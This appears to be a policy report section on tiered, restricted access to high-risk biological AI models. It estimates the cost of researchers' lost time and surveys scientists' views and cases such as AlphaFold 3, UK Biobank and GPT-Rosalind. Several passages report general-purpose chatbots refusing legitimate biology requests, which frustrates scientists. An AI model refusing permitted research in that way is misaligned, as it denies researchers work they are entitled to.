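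*The Importance of Confidential Microdata for Economic Research* (Nagaraj, Stipanicic and Tranchero, 2026) found that papers using the Census Bureau's confidential data reach top journals more often and are cited more, but that most users of the data are established researchers at prestigious institutions. These researchers would probably have published well anyway, so part of the apparent benefit comes from who gets access. A top access tier that required grant documents and institutional support might select its users in a similar way, and most of the research lost would then be by younger scientists and smaller universities.

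Human genetic data would make a closer comparison than tax records. Bloomfield and colleagues write that NIH's committees sometimes take months to grant access, which indicates how long delays can be but not the average wait.

### Which losses would carry over

Much of what slows BSL-4 scientists does not apply to computational work. *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress* lists three sources of delay in its title, and computational work would face mainly the regulations.

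| Source of delay | Select agent laboratory | Monitored version | Sealed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting of people | One to nine months | Carries over | Carries over, probably at the slow end |
| Approval of projects | Up to five months for dual-use research | Carries over | Carries over |
| Release of material | Weeks to many months for proof that a pathogen is dead | Hours or days, with enough output checkers | The same, plus inspection of media |
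| Record-keeping | By hand, down to small transfers between containers | Mostly automatic | Mostly automatic |
| Travel and escorts | Common for visitors | None | Carries over |
| Suits, decontamination and live animals | Hours per visit, or months per experiment | None | None |

Computing has the clearest advantage in record-keeping. Casman told Grant that scientists had to report precise volumes even when they moved a sample between containers within a laboratory. A computer logs every job automatically. Applications, renewals and training would still take researchers' time.

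Approval would probably be as slow as it is for laboratory work, because both depend on committees. Under the dual-use policy, an experiment conceived between meetings had to wait for the next one unless the members could arrange an emergency session, which they were sometimes too busy to do. Such delays hurt computational work more than laboratory work, because a biologist may plan one experiment for months, while someone working with a model might want to change direction several times in a week. Approving a whole project, with room to vary it, would avoid much of the delay.

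Berger and colleagues report that many institutions cut back or ended visiting scientist programmes for their select agent laboratories, because the host usually had to clear each visitor again even if the visitor's own institution had already done so. This would be a particular difficulty for a sealed facility, because nearly all of its users would be visitors.

### The price of lost time

A simple formula puts a price on the delays:

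cost of lost time = researchers × yearly cost of each × share of time lost

Take 200 researchers who each cost $250,000 a year, including overheads and equipment. If each loses 20% of the year:

200 × $250,000 × 20% = $10 million a year

The number of researchers and their cost are assumptions, and 20% is the lower end of one scientist's estimate of his own paperwork. Another way to estimate the share of working time lost is to add up its parts. Suppose a user of the monitored version works 1,700 hours a year, and spends 40 hours on applications and renewals (2.4%) and one hour on each of 26 output requests (1.5%). Suppose the user also waits three months for vetting at the start of a three-year project and wastes half of that time (4.2%). The total is about 8%.

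For the sealed version, 20 four-hour trips add 4.7%. If vetting takes seven and a half months, the middle of Hensley's range, it accounts for 10.4% instead of 4.2%, and the total becomes 19%. These figures assume the researcher's work depends entirely on the tier. Someone who needs it one day a week would lose much less.

The published evidence suggests shares on either side of 20%:

| Share of time lost | Basis | Cost with 30 researchers | Cost with 200 researchers |
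|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | Monitored version, built up from its parts | $0.6 million | $4 million |
| 20% | Low end of one researcher's estimate, and close to the sealed version | $1.5 million | $10 million |
| 25% | High end of the same estimate | $1.9 million | $12.5 million |
| 35% | Ebola's rise in cost relative to *Klebsiella*, if the laws caused all of it | $2.6 million | $17.5 million |
| 50% | Work that takes twice as long | $3.8 million | $25 million |
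| 73% | Anthrax's rise relative to *Klebsiella*, if the laws caused all of it | $5.5 million | $36.5 million |

The 35% and 73% rows overstate the time lost to restrictions because they count every extra dollar per paper as lost time. Some of that money paid for guards and cameras, which the facility's budget already covers. A share between 8% and 25% seems more plausible for computing.

With 30 users, lost time in that range adds $0.6–1.9 million to the $4.4 million annual cost of the cheapest monitored version. Lost time matters more as the number of users grows, because the facility's cost per user falls while the time lost per user doesn't. With 300 users, the monitored version costs about $10 million a year, and a 20% loss of time costs $15 million. Spending more on vetting officers and output checkers would then be worthwhile if it saved even a few per cent of users' time.

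The formula leaves out research that is never done, so its cost estimate falls when researchers leave the field. If half of the 200 researchers switched to unregulated topics, the estimated cost of lost time would fall from $10 million to $5 million, even though the field would have lost 100 scientists. The loss to society depends on what they do instead. A biologist who replaces botulinum toxin with another reagent may lose very little, but the closure of a coronavirus laboratory could seriously weaken the response to the next outbreak.

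## What scientists say about working under restricted access

Estimates of lost time leave out scientists who would refuse to use a top tier. Nobody can observe how many would refuse, but biologists, model developers and biosecurity experts have said what they would accept and what they object to. Most were discussing milder controls, such as registration or a hosted service. Their objections concern inconvenience, the loss of reproducibility and peer review, and distrust of whoever decides on access.

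### Where the opinions come from

The most detailed opinions come from the project behind the NTI framework. Carter and Butchello first interviewed six developers and funders of biological AI tools, databases and similar resources who had introduced managed access or considered it. They then collected views from fifteen more people on managed access and on an early version of the framework. They also circulated a full draft before a virtual workshop on 24 September 2025 and asked for comments on each part.

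More than 30 experts contributed, but only eight of the 30 named in the published list give a university as their affiliation. Most of the others work for national laboratories, policy institutes, biosecurity organisations or funders, including Sentinel Bio, which paid for the project. Carter and Butchello attribute views to "many" or "several" interviewees without giving numbers, so it is hard to tell how common each view was.

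Scientists who design proteins are better represented in *Response to NIST Request for Information (RFI) on Safety Considerations* (Curtis, Johnson and colleagues, 2024). People associated with Rosetta Commons sent it to NIST in December 2024, after the agency asked for information on the safety of chemical and biological AI models. Rosetta Commons is a consortium of developers and scientists from over 100 laboratories, and its tools include RoseTTAFold. The document drew on a roundtable, a workshop and an anonymous two-minute survey. Curtis and colleagues showed a link to the survey on an auditorium screen at a conference in Denmark, then posted it on the consortium's Slack channels. About three-quarters of the responses came from the conference, and most respondents were European. Between 48 and 54 people answered each question, but Curtis and colleagues give no response rate.

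Survey respondents varied widely in their views on whether safety or security concerns sometimes justify limiting access to protein design tools or methods. Most thought the justifications offered in past cases had not been credible. Roughly half had come across at least one published article whose safety or security implications worried them. If the 53 people who answered that question had been a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 37% to 63%, but they chose to respond, so the real uncertainty is larger. No larger survey of life scientists or model developers on this subject appears to have been published since.

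The National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025) reports what individuals said at a workshop for researchers, journal editors, repository managers and funders, rather than the result of a vote. Some of them had also contributed to the NTI project, including Jim Brase of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, Girish Patangay of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative and Jassi Pannu. Carter moderated one session. Agreement between the two projects is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

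The endorsement at the Asilomar anniversary meeting in February 2025 involved the most people, more than 100, but it is the least specific. According to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*, each accepted statement had the support of at least 10% of those attending, which leaves open what the others thought. *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, by Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, describes the statement on AI as a plea to prevent "deliberately harmful applications such as bioweapons development", a goal few scientists would dispute. Four of the paper's 12 authors had signed the statement. It also called for controls on access to data, but signing it did not commit anyone to spending months being vetted.

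### Inconvenience

Many of the NTI interviewees thought that confirming an email address and an institutional affiliation could reduce risk without burdening users much, since scientists already do this for other resources.

Many also thought that a good hosted service would attract users. An API supplies the computers needed to run a model and requires less expertise than running it oneself. The host could add tutorials, keep the tools up to date and let users compare similar models. Curtis and colleagues credit web servers with bringing protein design tools to more people. An interviewee for NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) noted that a growing number of companies offer biological design through web interfaces or APIs.

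Carter and Butchello think, however, that such a platform may suit lower-risk tools best, because there are many similar tools and many kinds of user. A top tier with 30 users would have few models to compare and much less money for tutorials and polish. Its users would also be specialists who could probably install the models themselves.

Scientists complain more sharply when controls hold up legitimate work, as with slow decisions on access to NIH's genetic data and refusals by general-purpose chatbots. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, a company blog post, quotes Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, who described his daily experience of using frontier AI for bioengineering in May 2026 as "one of frustration". A top tier might help such users, because an operator who had already vetted them could let them use a model with fewer refusals.

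To reduce delay, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend that the government guarantee a fast response to every access request, and that the rules be clear enough that scientists spend little time debating which ones apply. Meeting such a guarantee would depend on staffing. More output checkers could keep the wait for results short, but the operator could not guarantee how long another agency would take to check a foreign scientist's background.

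Restricting access also inconveniences developers. Carter and Butchello point out that even simple registration is hard to maintain at an institution with few resources or high staff turnover. Curtis and colleagues warn that small academic groups may be unable to run mandatory access controls at all, in which case nobody would get the model. They want any controls on academic models to come with outside support, which a publicly funded platform would provide.

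Even with funding, scientists who restrict access to their models could get less credit toward promotion. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance*, written by a University of Virginia academic who serves on promotion committees, reports that it took years to persuade those committees to value open-source software, and that most still would not count a managed release as a meaningful contribution. Jennifer Gibson of Dryad, a repository for research data, told the National Academies workshop that researchers need academic credit, and suggested giving it for a formally registered risk analysis. That would reward the risk analysis, but a committee might still prefer a candidate whose model anyone could download.

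### Reproducibility and peer review

Most scientific journals and many funders require researchers to share their data and tools openly. Several of the NTI case-study interviewees had negotiated with publishers over what to release in full. A group at a US national laboratory had the most trouble. Its model predicts how epidemics would spread through the United States and contains detailed data on the country's geography and population, so the government sponsor restricted it to federal agencies. The group runs the scenarios an agency requests and presents the results in briefings. It said the restriction had made publishing much harder, because very few journals accept results from a model that readers cannot obtain.

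Curtis and colleagues argue more broadly that without a model's code or weights, other researchers cannot reproduce its results and often cannot build on it. In one project, scientists ran AlphaFold's network in reverse to search for a sequence that would fold into a desired protein structure. Another project adapted an existing model to predict how mutations affect a protein's stability. Neither would have been possible on a server that only accepts queries and returns answers.

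This is a stronger argument against an API than against a top tier. Some APIs let users train a model further on their own data, but usually without access to its weights. In the monitored version of the top tier, vetted users would run their own code next to the model and could in principle alter it or run it in reverse, but they could not take the altered model away or give it to a colleague outside. Curtis and colleagues say that any access controls should not limit further development by third parties. Neither version of the top tier would fully meet that condition.

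The usual reply is to give reviewers special access. Some NTI interviewees thought a platform could satisfy peer review by opening the full code, data and weights when necessary, and one participant suggested that journals set up or support such platforms themselves. A leading journal, *Science*, has already published a study whose materials were not all open. The study tested whether AI-designed sequences could get past the screening of DNA orders, and Microsoft arranged tiered access to its data and tools with IBBIS, an international biosecurity organisation.

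Reviewer access would be harder to arrange in a top tier. Reviewers would need the same vetting as users, which could take longer than the review itself if it took one to nine months, as it has for select agents. A standing group of cleared reviewers would avoid the wait, but if only about 30 scientists qualified for the tier, they would mostly be reviewing one another's work.

Reviewer access also doesn't help a reader who doubts a result two years later. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told the workshop that total openness should perhaps no longer be the default, and pointed out that scientists already control access to data on human subjects. That is a fair precedent for data but a less convincing one for models, because other scientists need a model to make new predictions as well as to check old ones.

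Bloomfield and colleagues argue that if the most dangerous data were well controlled, developers could worry less about releasing models openly, because outsiders would lack the data needed to retrain them for harm. The reproducibility problem would then no longer affect most models, though it would still affect any trained on the controlled data.

### Distrust of whoever decides

Some members of the Rosetta community told Curtis and colleagues they suspected that developers had used claims of biosecurity risk to delay or withhold models for commercial reasons, and could do so again. Some doubted that safety was Google DeepMind's only reason for withholding the weights of AlphaMissense, which predicts the effects of mutations in human proteins. The dispute over AlphaFold 3 deepened this suspicion.

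In the document's examples, a company restricts its own product. Respondents who disbelieved DeepMind might believe a public body with nothing to sell, but the survey did not ask about one. Answers varied on whether limits can be justified at all, which suggests that at least some respondents accept limits in principle but doubt the reasons given so far.

Applicants have complained that some NIH decisions on access to genetic data seemed arbitrary, obscure or meant to prevent disfavoured research, and Bloomfield and colleagues say such decisions are difficult or impossible to appeal. NTI interviewees warned that some foreign scientists might avoid a US government platform and that others might be afraid to identify themselves. If ten of 30 users stayed away for these reasons, the annual cost per user of the cheapest monitored version would rise from $147,000 to about $220,000.

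Interviewees also worried about unequal treatment. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that tests of legitimacy often favour established, well-funded institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. Multiple interviewees wanted flexible criteria, and one wanted a person rather than an automated check to assess applicants' submissions. Rosetta Commons' *Debating the balance between model openness and biosecurity guardrails* (2026), which summarises an article in *Nature*, reports that some experts favour strict gatekeeping, while others worry about researchers in poorly funded places who depend on open software to study disease.

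Experts also disagree about how much scientists themselves should decide. Most respondents to the Rosetta survey felt confident that they could judge the safety and security of their own research. Imperiale, however, said that researchers often overlook the risks of their work, and that he had not known of the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty banning such weapons, until he joined a government advisory board. Gibson thought a tiered system would be relatively easy to build but that researchers should not be responsible for creating and running it.

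Bloomfield and colleagues propose that an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics, set the rules. Scientists could appeal to a neutral body that is neither hostile to them nor made up of their funders. The rules would bind companies as well as government grantees, which might ease the suspicion that firms restrict models when it suits them. Appeals would probably cost little, because a tier this small would start few projects.

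An appeal does little for scientists who never apply because they fear being identified, since vetting requires a name and the platform logs every job. Foreign users may also see little difference between an American board and an American agency. Participants in the National Academies workshop suggested designing controlled platforms through international collaboration, but one NTI interviewee expected such collaboration to complicate governance.

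### From mild restrictions to a sealed site

These opinions are mostly about registration, hosted services and vetted downloads. The top tier would be stricter, and the objections would change with it:

| Objection | Hosted API | Monitored version | Sealed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconvenience | Often less work than installing the model | Vetting, and a check on every result | The same, plus travel to the site |
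| Difficulty of repeating a published result | Anyone the host admits can try | Only vetted users can try | Only vetted users who travel can try |
| Difficulty of altering the model | Usually impossible, though some hosts allow further training | Possible, but the altered model stays inside | The same |
| Distrust of the operator | The operator can see queries | The operator also knows each user's identity and project | The operator also controls entry to the building |

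Some people who build such systems support strict controls. Brase told the workshop that tiered policies are difficult to apply because some products, such as a system for designing biological molecules, cannot be released in part, and because developers lose control of a product once anybody has it. This is an argument for keeping the weights on a platform rather than sending the full model to vetted users, which the NTI framework allows even at its highest level. But another participant said the strongest measures should be limited to the most serious threats, and the group discussing epidemic models expected resistance to access limits because computer scientists are used to openness.

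A US national laboratory that combines AI models with experiments for biodefence has the closest thing to a sealed site described in the NTI interviews. Outsiders can use the combined systems only at the laboratory and under direct supervision. The laboratory hoped to take on more partners, but its visitors might describe the arrangement differently.

No one seems to have surveyed biologists on whether they would travel to a guarded room, leave their phones outside and wait for someone to inspect their results. Researchers who use health records in trusted research environments already work under some of these restrictions, but many of them have no open copy of the records to use instead. It would be more useful to survey the scientists who would need the restricted models, telling them how long they would have to wait and asking what they would use instead.

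Records of actual use would be better still. In early 2026 Jaime Yassif of NTI wrote that the organisation would work with partners on a platform to demonstrate managed access. If its operators recorded how many people started an application, how many gave up and how many never returned after their first project, they could measure reluctance directly, at least for the milder controls.

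## What scientists have done when open models were available

Scientists have already had to choose between restricted and open biological models, most visibly after Google DeepMind published AlphaFold 3 in 2024. Its restrictions were far milder than those of a BSL-4 equivalent would be, yet other developers began to release alternatives within about four months. The case shows how quickly a substitute can appear when the data needed to build it are public. It is weaker evidence about models that depend on data outsiders cannot get.

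### AlphaFold 3 and its reproductions

AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs, which AlphaFold 2 could not do. *Nature* published the paper on 8 May 2024 without the model's code or weights. Scientists could use the model only through a web server, for non-commercial work. The server capped daily predictions and offered only a fixed list of small molecules, so a chemist with a new candidate drug could not test it there.

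Stephanie Wankowicz, a computational biologist at the University of California, San Francisco, said structural biologists were exchanging emails about the AlphaFold 3 paper within an hour of its publication, according to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst*. They complained that they could not test or reproduce the paper's claims. On 14 May, Wankowicz and her co-authors sent *Nature* a letter saying they were "disappointed with the lack of code, or even executables", as reported in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024). About 500 scientists had signed it when DeepMind promised to release the model, including its weights, for academic use within six months. More than 1,000 eventually signed.

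It is unclear how much biosecurity influenced the original decision. The ASBMB Today opinion article *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source* notes that *Nature*'s editor-in-chief appeared to cite it but that DeepMind never explicitly did. DeepMind said it aimed to balance research access against commercial interests, according to a *Nature* news item quoted in Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*. DeepMind's sister company Isomorphic Labs was using the model to discover drugs. The protest is therefore evidence of how scientists respond to a commercial restriction, and they might have been more patient with one that a public body had justified on safety grounds.

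DeepMind released the AlphaFold 3 code on 11 November 2024, as it had promised. Anyone could download the code for non-commercial use, but only academics could get the weights, and they had to request them. Approval took two to three days, according to *AlphaFold 3 source code released today* (Goddard, 2024), a message to a mailing list for users of molecular software. At least two other developers had already released similar models, and more followed.

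| Date | Release | Time since the AlphaFold 3 paper | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | HelixFold3, from the Chinese company Baidu | Nearly 4 months | Non-commercial |
| September 2024 | Chai-1, from the start-up Chai Discovery | 4 months | Non-commercial at first, later any use |
| November 2024 | AlphaFold 3's own code | 6 months | Non-commercial, weights for academics on request |
| November 2024 | Boltz-1, from a team at MIT | 6 months | Any use |
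| June 2025 | Boltz-2, its successor | 13 months | Any use |
| October 2025 | OpenFold3 preview, from the OpenFold consortium | Over 17 months | Any use |

DeepMind had not yet released AlphaFold 3's code when the developers of HelixFold3 and Chai-1 built their models, so they worked from the description in the paper and from protein structures that anyone can download. Carter and Butchello point out in their framework that someone with a model's code, its training data and enough computing power can produce a model that performs equally well. In this case, a detailed description was enough to replace the code.

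*AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026), a survey of the field based on expert interviews, reports that scientists were widely using Boltz-2 to predict protein structures by spring 2026. "Widely" is imprecise, and citations can't show how many scientists use a model, because a paper that introduces a rival model cites AlphaFold 3 whether or not its authors ever used it. Pfizer's signed agreement with Boltz to train models on Pfizer's data is better evidence of demand.

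The licence was probably a bigger reason for these substitutes than the delay. If a scientist costs $250,000 a year and wastes half of a three-working-day wait, the delay costs only about $1,700. But companies could not get the weights at all. Two of the first three substitutes came from companies, and the third, Boltz-1, allowed commercial use from the start. A top tier with 30 users would exclude nearly everyone, including many scientists with the skill to build a replacement.

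Nobody had told Boltz-1's developers that an open structure predictor would be dangerous, but some of those scientists might well refuse to reproduce a model that predicts how a virus could spread more easily. Even so, if just one team releases a substitute, everyone else can download it.

### UK Biobank, where no open copy exists

UK Biobank is the opposite case. It holds genetic and health records for half a million British volunteers, and for years approved researchers downloaded the data to their own computers. In 2021 it opened an online platform, run by DNAnexus, and in 2024 it began making the platform, rather than downloads, the normal way to use the data. Bloomfield and colleagues list DNAnexus among the health platforms that show trusted research environments can work at scale.

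Scientists who dislike the platform cannot switch to an open version of the same records. They can only apply separately to another country's collection, which has different volunteers, or change their research question. Their continued use of the platform is therefore weak evidence that they are content with it. The platform also lets them work with the volunteers' complete genomes, which are far too large for most universities to download and store.

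The count of more than 18,000 approved researchers, mentioned earlier, dates from 2024, the year of the change, so it cannot show whether use rose or fell afterwards. It may also include researchers who never logged in. Any later increase would be hard to interpret because UK Biobank keeps adding data that attract new users. A better test would follow researchers who already had downloaded copies of the data and record how many moved their projects to the platform, how many published less and how many stopped.

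Complaints would be just as hard to interpret without that record. Researchers pay for computing on the platform, whereas many could use a university cluster without a direct charge, and they have to adapt software they wrote for their own machines. Even so, they may prefer the platform to losing the data. The case supports only the narrow conclusion that a restricted environment can keep a large community of researchers when it is the only source of something they need. The economists who used guarded Census Bureau rooms were in much the same position.

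### Vetted access to AI models

GPT-Rosalind is the clearest recent test of whether life scientists will accept vetting. It is a version of OpenAI's general-purpose models specialised for biology, drug discovery and medicine. OpenAI hosts the model and keeps the weights. The first customers at its launch in April 2026 were the drug companies Amgen and Moderna, the Allen Institute and the equipment maker Thermo Fisher, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026).

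In May, OpenAI expanded the programme to give free access to selected developers and government partners working on biodefence, including Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the vaccine initiative CEPI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model*. Two organisations, Fourth Eon and SecureDNA, used the model to help screen DNA orders. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5* (2026) says that in September the model left preview and became available to eligible organisations worldwide, with published prices from 5 October.

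OpenAI offered GPT-Rosalind to academic laboratories later. Under a plan announced in October, US university laboratories that pass vetting get up to 30 free seats each for up to 12 months, according to the Russian news report *OpenAI бесплатно предоставит биологам доступ к специализированной модели GPT-Rosalind* (2026). The plan does not include API access, so participants cannot build the model into their own automated programs through it.

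OpenAI's help page *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes how an institution gets access. An authorised employee verifies the organisation and explains the intended use. After OpenAI approves the application, a verified owner or administrator accepts the terms and prices, and the organisation then gives individual users permission. The Discovery tier covers everyday work such as reading literature and analysing data, and the Research tier covers frontier biology. An organisation approved for Discovery needs a further review to use Research.

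These controls resemble the first steps of the monitored version but are lighter. OpenAI asks one organisation to apply on behalf of many users, so each scientist does little of the paperwork. Users also receive the model's answers without waiting for a person to check them. Scientists who accept this arrangement might still refuse an individual background check or a queue for output checking.

OpenAI has named roughly ten customers and partners, but the announcements and the help page do not include the number of organisations that applied, the number approved or how often their scientists use the model. The named customers are also unusual, because a large drug company has lawyers and security staff who can complete an application, and OpenAI has a commercial reason to publicise the best-known ones. Academic uptake of free seats would show only that laboratories accept vetting when they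 can use the model without charge.

Scientists who do not apply for access to GPT-Rosalind have a close substitute in OpenAI's standard models. Anyone can use these models with a free OpenAI plugin that connects them to more than 50 biological databases and tools, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research*. OpenAI reported that GPT-Rosalind solved 75.1% of tasks on BixBench, a test of biological data analysis, and that its standard GPT-5.4 model solved 73.2%. GPT-Rosalind did better than GPT-5.4 on six of the 11 research tasks in LABBench2.

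An average advantage of two tasks in a hundred would hardly justify months of vetting, but it may understate the benefit. GPT-Rosalind did much better at designing the DNA and enzymes for cloning experiments. Vetted users may also get fewer refusals, and a scientist whose questions the standard model won't answer gains far more from vetting than the average gain.

In *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, OpenAI invites vetted organisations to use its mainline models for legitimate biological work. It directs only those that need its most capable biological models to GPT-Rosalind. If most applicants choose the mainline models, that would suggest they wanted fewer refusals more than a better model.

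### How open the riskiest tools are

A top tier might not include AlphaFold 3 or GPT-Rosalind. The best evidence on riskier tools comes from the Global Risk Index, which RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published in September 2025. Its researchers looked for tools in eight categories, including the design of viral vectors, the prediction of pathogens' properties and vaccine design.

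*Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) reports that the search found 1,131 tools, of which 890 came from the literature, 196 from expert suggestions and 45 from a targeted search. Chan and colleagues, who also summarise the index, give a total of 1,107. The index's researchers shortlisted 367 tools that might be at the frontier and chose 57 of them, with a mix of tasks and designs, for detailed assessment. They scored each one on its potential for misuse and on its maturity and availability.

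RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of 57 tools "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning they need a closer look. The other 29 needed no immediate action. Chan and colleagues report that 47 of the 57 tools (82.5%) had at least one open component, and that eight of the 13 Red tools (61.5%) were fully open.

A top tier would come too late for those eight, because anyone may already have a copy. It could control at most the other five, and probably fewer, since a tool that is not fully open may still have public weights. The developers would also have to agree to move their models into it.

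The 61.5% figure is imprecise because it rests on only 13 tools, and reclassifying one would change it by about eight percentage points. The score also counts availability, so an open tool was more likely to be rated Red than an equally capable closed one, and the open share of the most capable tools could be lower. But the researchers found no correlation between a tool's capabilities for misuse and how accessible it was, so developers do not seem to have been holding back the riskier tools.

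Few developers had added other protections. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a separate survey in which only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards. It also notes that DeepMind lets only selected researchers use AlphaProteo, which designs proteins that bind to a chosen target, while the weights of another tool, ConoDL, are open to anyone.

The index describes tools that existed in 2025, and more than half of the 57 had appeared in the 18 months before the research. A regulator could still place future tools in a top tier before their developers released them. That would require many countries to cooperate, since the 57 tools came from 24 countries and the tools on the full list came from 76.

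Developers have continued to release open models since then. In December 2025, the University of Washington released RFdiffusion3 as open-source software. It designs proteins in full atomic detail about ten times faster than its predecessor. Teran also reports that Isomorphic Labs and Nabla, another protein design company, do not let outsiders use their latest models, and that the Chinese company Alibaba may be shifting from open models to closed ones. Developers of open substitutes could stop releasing new ones, but they cannot take back those they have already released.

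### When it is worth working inside

These cases suggest a simple rule. A scientist will work inside the top tier if the restricted model is worth enough more than the best model available outside:

value of restricted model − value of best outside model > cost of delay + cost of effort

The best outside model is often open, but it can also be a closed model that anyone can rent, like GPT-5.4. UK Biobank has no close outside equivalent, so its advantage over the alternatives is large and researchers put up with the platform. For many users of AlphaFold 3, its advantage shrank almost to nothing once Boltz-1 appeared.

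The right side comes from the earlier estimates of lost time. For a scientist who costs $250,000 a year, applications and output requests in the monitored version take 3.9% of working time, or about $9,750 a year. A three-month wait for vetting, half of it wasted, adds a one-time cost of $31,250.

Suppose the restricted model initially saves the scientist a fifth of the year, worth $50,000, compared with the best outside model. Suppose also that outside models improve faster, so this advantage halves each year.

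| Year inside | Advantage of restricted model | Yearly delay and effort | Vetting | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50,000 | $9,750 | $31,250 | $9,000 |
| 2 | $25,000 | $9,750 | None | $15,250 |
| 3 | $12,500 | $9,750 | None | $2,750 |
| 4 | $6,250 | $9,750 | None | −$3,500 |

The scientist should join, stay for three years and then leave. The total benefit is $27,000, which is modest given that joining initially saves a fifth of the working year.

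For a colleague who applies a year later, the advantage has already fallen to $25,000. After the yearly costs and vetting, the colleague loses $16,000 in the first year and recovers only $2,750 of it in the next, so the colleague should not apply. A top tier could therefore keep its existing users for a while after it had stopped attracting new ones, and a count of current users would overstate how well it was doing.

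The sealed version fails this test from the start. Travel raises the yearly cost to $21,500, and the longer vetting costs about $78,000. To break even, a scientist would need an initial advantage worth about $81,000, or nearly a third of a working year. Some work would meet that standard, such as a project that no outside model could do at all, but routine protein design would not.

These figures count the scientist's time as the only burden and apply to a project that depends fully on the model. They leave out the fear of being identified and the other objections that scientists raised in interviews. They also leave out an advantage of the open model, which is that scientists can share it with colleagues. A scientist who already has clearance for other work would spend less time on vetting and might find it worthwhile even for a small advantage.

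The speed at which outside models catch up matters most. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open general-purpose models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. If an operator installed the best closed model in a top tier and never updated it, an open model would match it about four months later. In the example, four months of the full advantage are worth $16,700, which is less than the cost of vetting. Vetting would take up three of those months if the scientist applied on the day of installation.

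An operator who kept updating the model would preserve the four-month lead. The $50,000 advantage might then last, and the scientist would gain about $90,000 over three years instead of $27,000. The cost of keeping users therefore includes updates. In the sealed version, the developer would have to keep supplying new models, and staff would have to carry in and inspect each one.

The four-month figure does not apply directly to biological models. A small open tool can sometimes outperform a much larger model. Teran cites a November 2025 benchmarking study in which specialised models predicted gene expression better than general DNA models. Since almost any laboratory can afford to train a small model, a restricted genome model might face competition on some tasks from the start. Open tools might never catch up on tasks that require private data.

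When users leave the tier, the cost for each remaining user rises, but the work of those who left does not necessarily stop. Researchers who gave up regulated pathogens often switched to unregulated ones. Similarly, a biologist who left the tier could continue the same project with an open model, and nobody would monitor it.

### Whether data controls would prevent substitutes

Bloomfield and colleagues propose to solve this problem by keeping within a controlled environment any new data on how changes to a virus affect its behaviour. Without that data, outsiders could not train a good substitute, however much computing power they had, so the left side of the inequality would stay large.

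When developers left viral proteins out of ESM3's training data, its performance on virus-related tests fell noticeably. Leaving viral genomes out of Evo 2's training data had a similar effect. This shows that a model can be excellent at general biology and still poor at viral tasks if it wasn't trained on viral data. Later training can partly restore the missing ability.

New evaluations in Teran's survey found that biological models still generalise badly, especially when they predict the effects of viral mutations or are tested on cases unlike their training data. A model trained on old viruses may therefore be a poor substitute for one trained on controlled data about a new virus.

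Commercial models also offer some support for the idea that controlled data might protect a top tier's lead, as private data may protect a company's. Isomorphic Labs has announced a drug design system with large performance gains, which it attributes to data and methods it has not published. AlphaFold 3 was easier to reproduce because its main training data were public. However, the Isomorphic system is too recent to show how long such a lead lasts.

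However, the experiments with ESM3 and Evo 2 removed viral sequences and proteins, which are only BDL-1 data, whereas the strictest levels cover functional data. The experiments did not test a model that has the sequences but lacks the functional data, which is what the scheme would produce. Some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and Bloomfield and colleagues describe their tiers as hypotheses that need further testing.

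Developers could settle how much functional data improves a model by training two versions of it, one with the data and one without, and comparing them on harmless viruses. If the version without the data performed nearly as well, the strict tiers would delay legitimate scientists and do little to stop substitutes.

Data controls would also work slowly because they cover only new data. The eight fully open Red tools would remain available, and the restricted models would gain an advantage only as controlled data accumulated. If a top tier opened on the day the rules took effect, its first users would gain nothing except access to models that developers had never released.

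Bloomfield and colleagues say that their framework can work in the long run only if every nation with significant biological laboratories adopts similar rules, because open data cross borders freely. A single laboratory elsewhere could undo much of the restriction by publishing comparable measurements. Producing such data takes a laboratory, skilled staff and often high containment, which makes it harder than training a model and gives regulators fewer places to watch.

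Much of the effort would fall on universities. Steph Guerra, who led a RAND study of safeguards, says in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) that many of drug and biotechnology companies' tools and data are already proprietary, and that open ones, including those from academia, are more worrying. University scientists have the strongest traditions of publishing, and they would lose credit and collaborators if a rule required them to deposit new measurements in a controlled platform. Some might stop making those measurements, just as some investigators stopped working with botulinum toxin.

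Data controls could do more to keep scientists inside a top tier than restrictions on models alone, because researchers were able to reproduce AlphaFold 3 from a published description and public data. Scientists who study how dangerous viruses change would be the most likely to enter, since they would need the controlled data and have no good substitute. Protein designers whose work does not involve such viruses would have little reason to enter.
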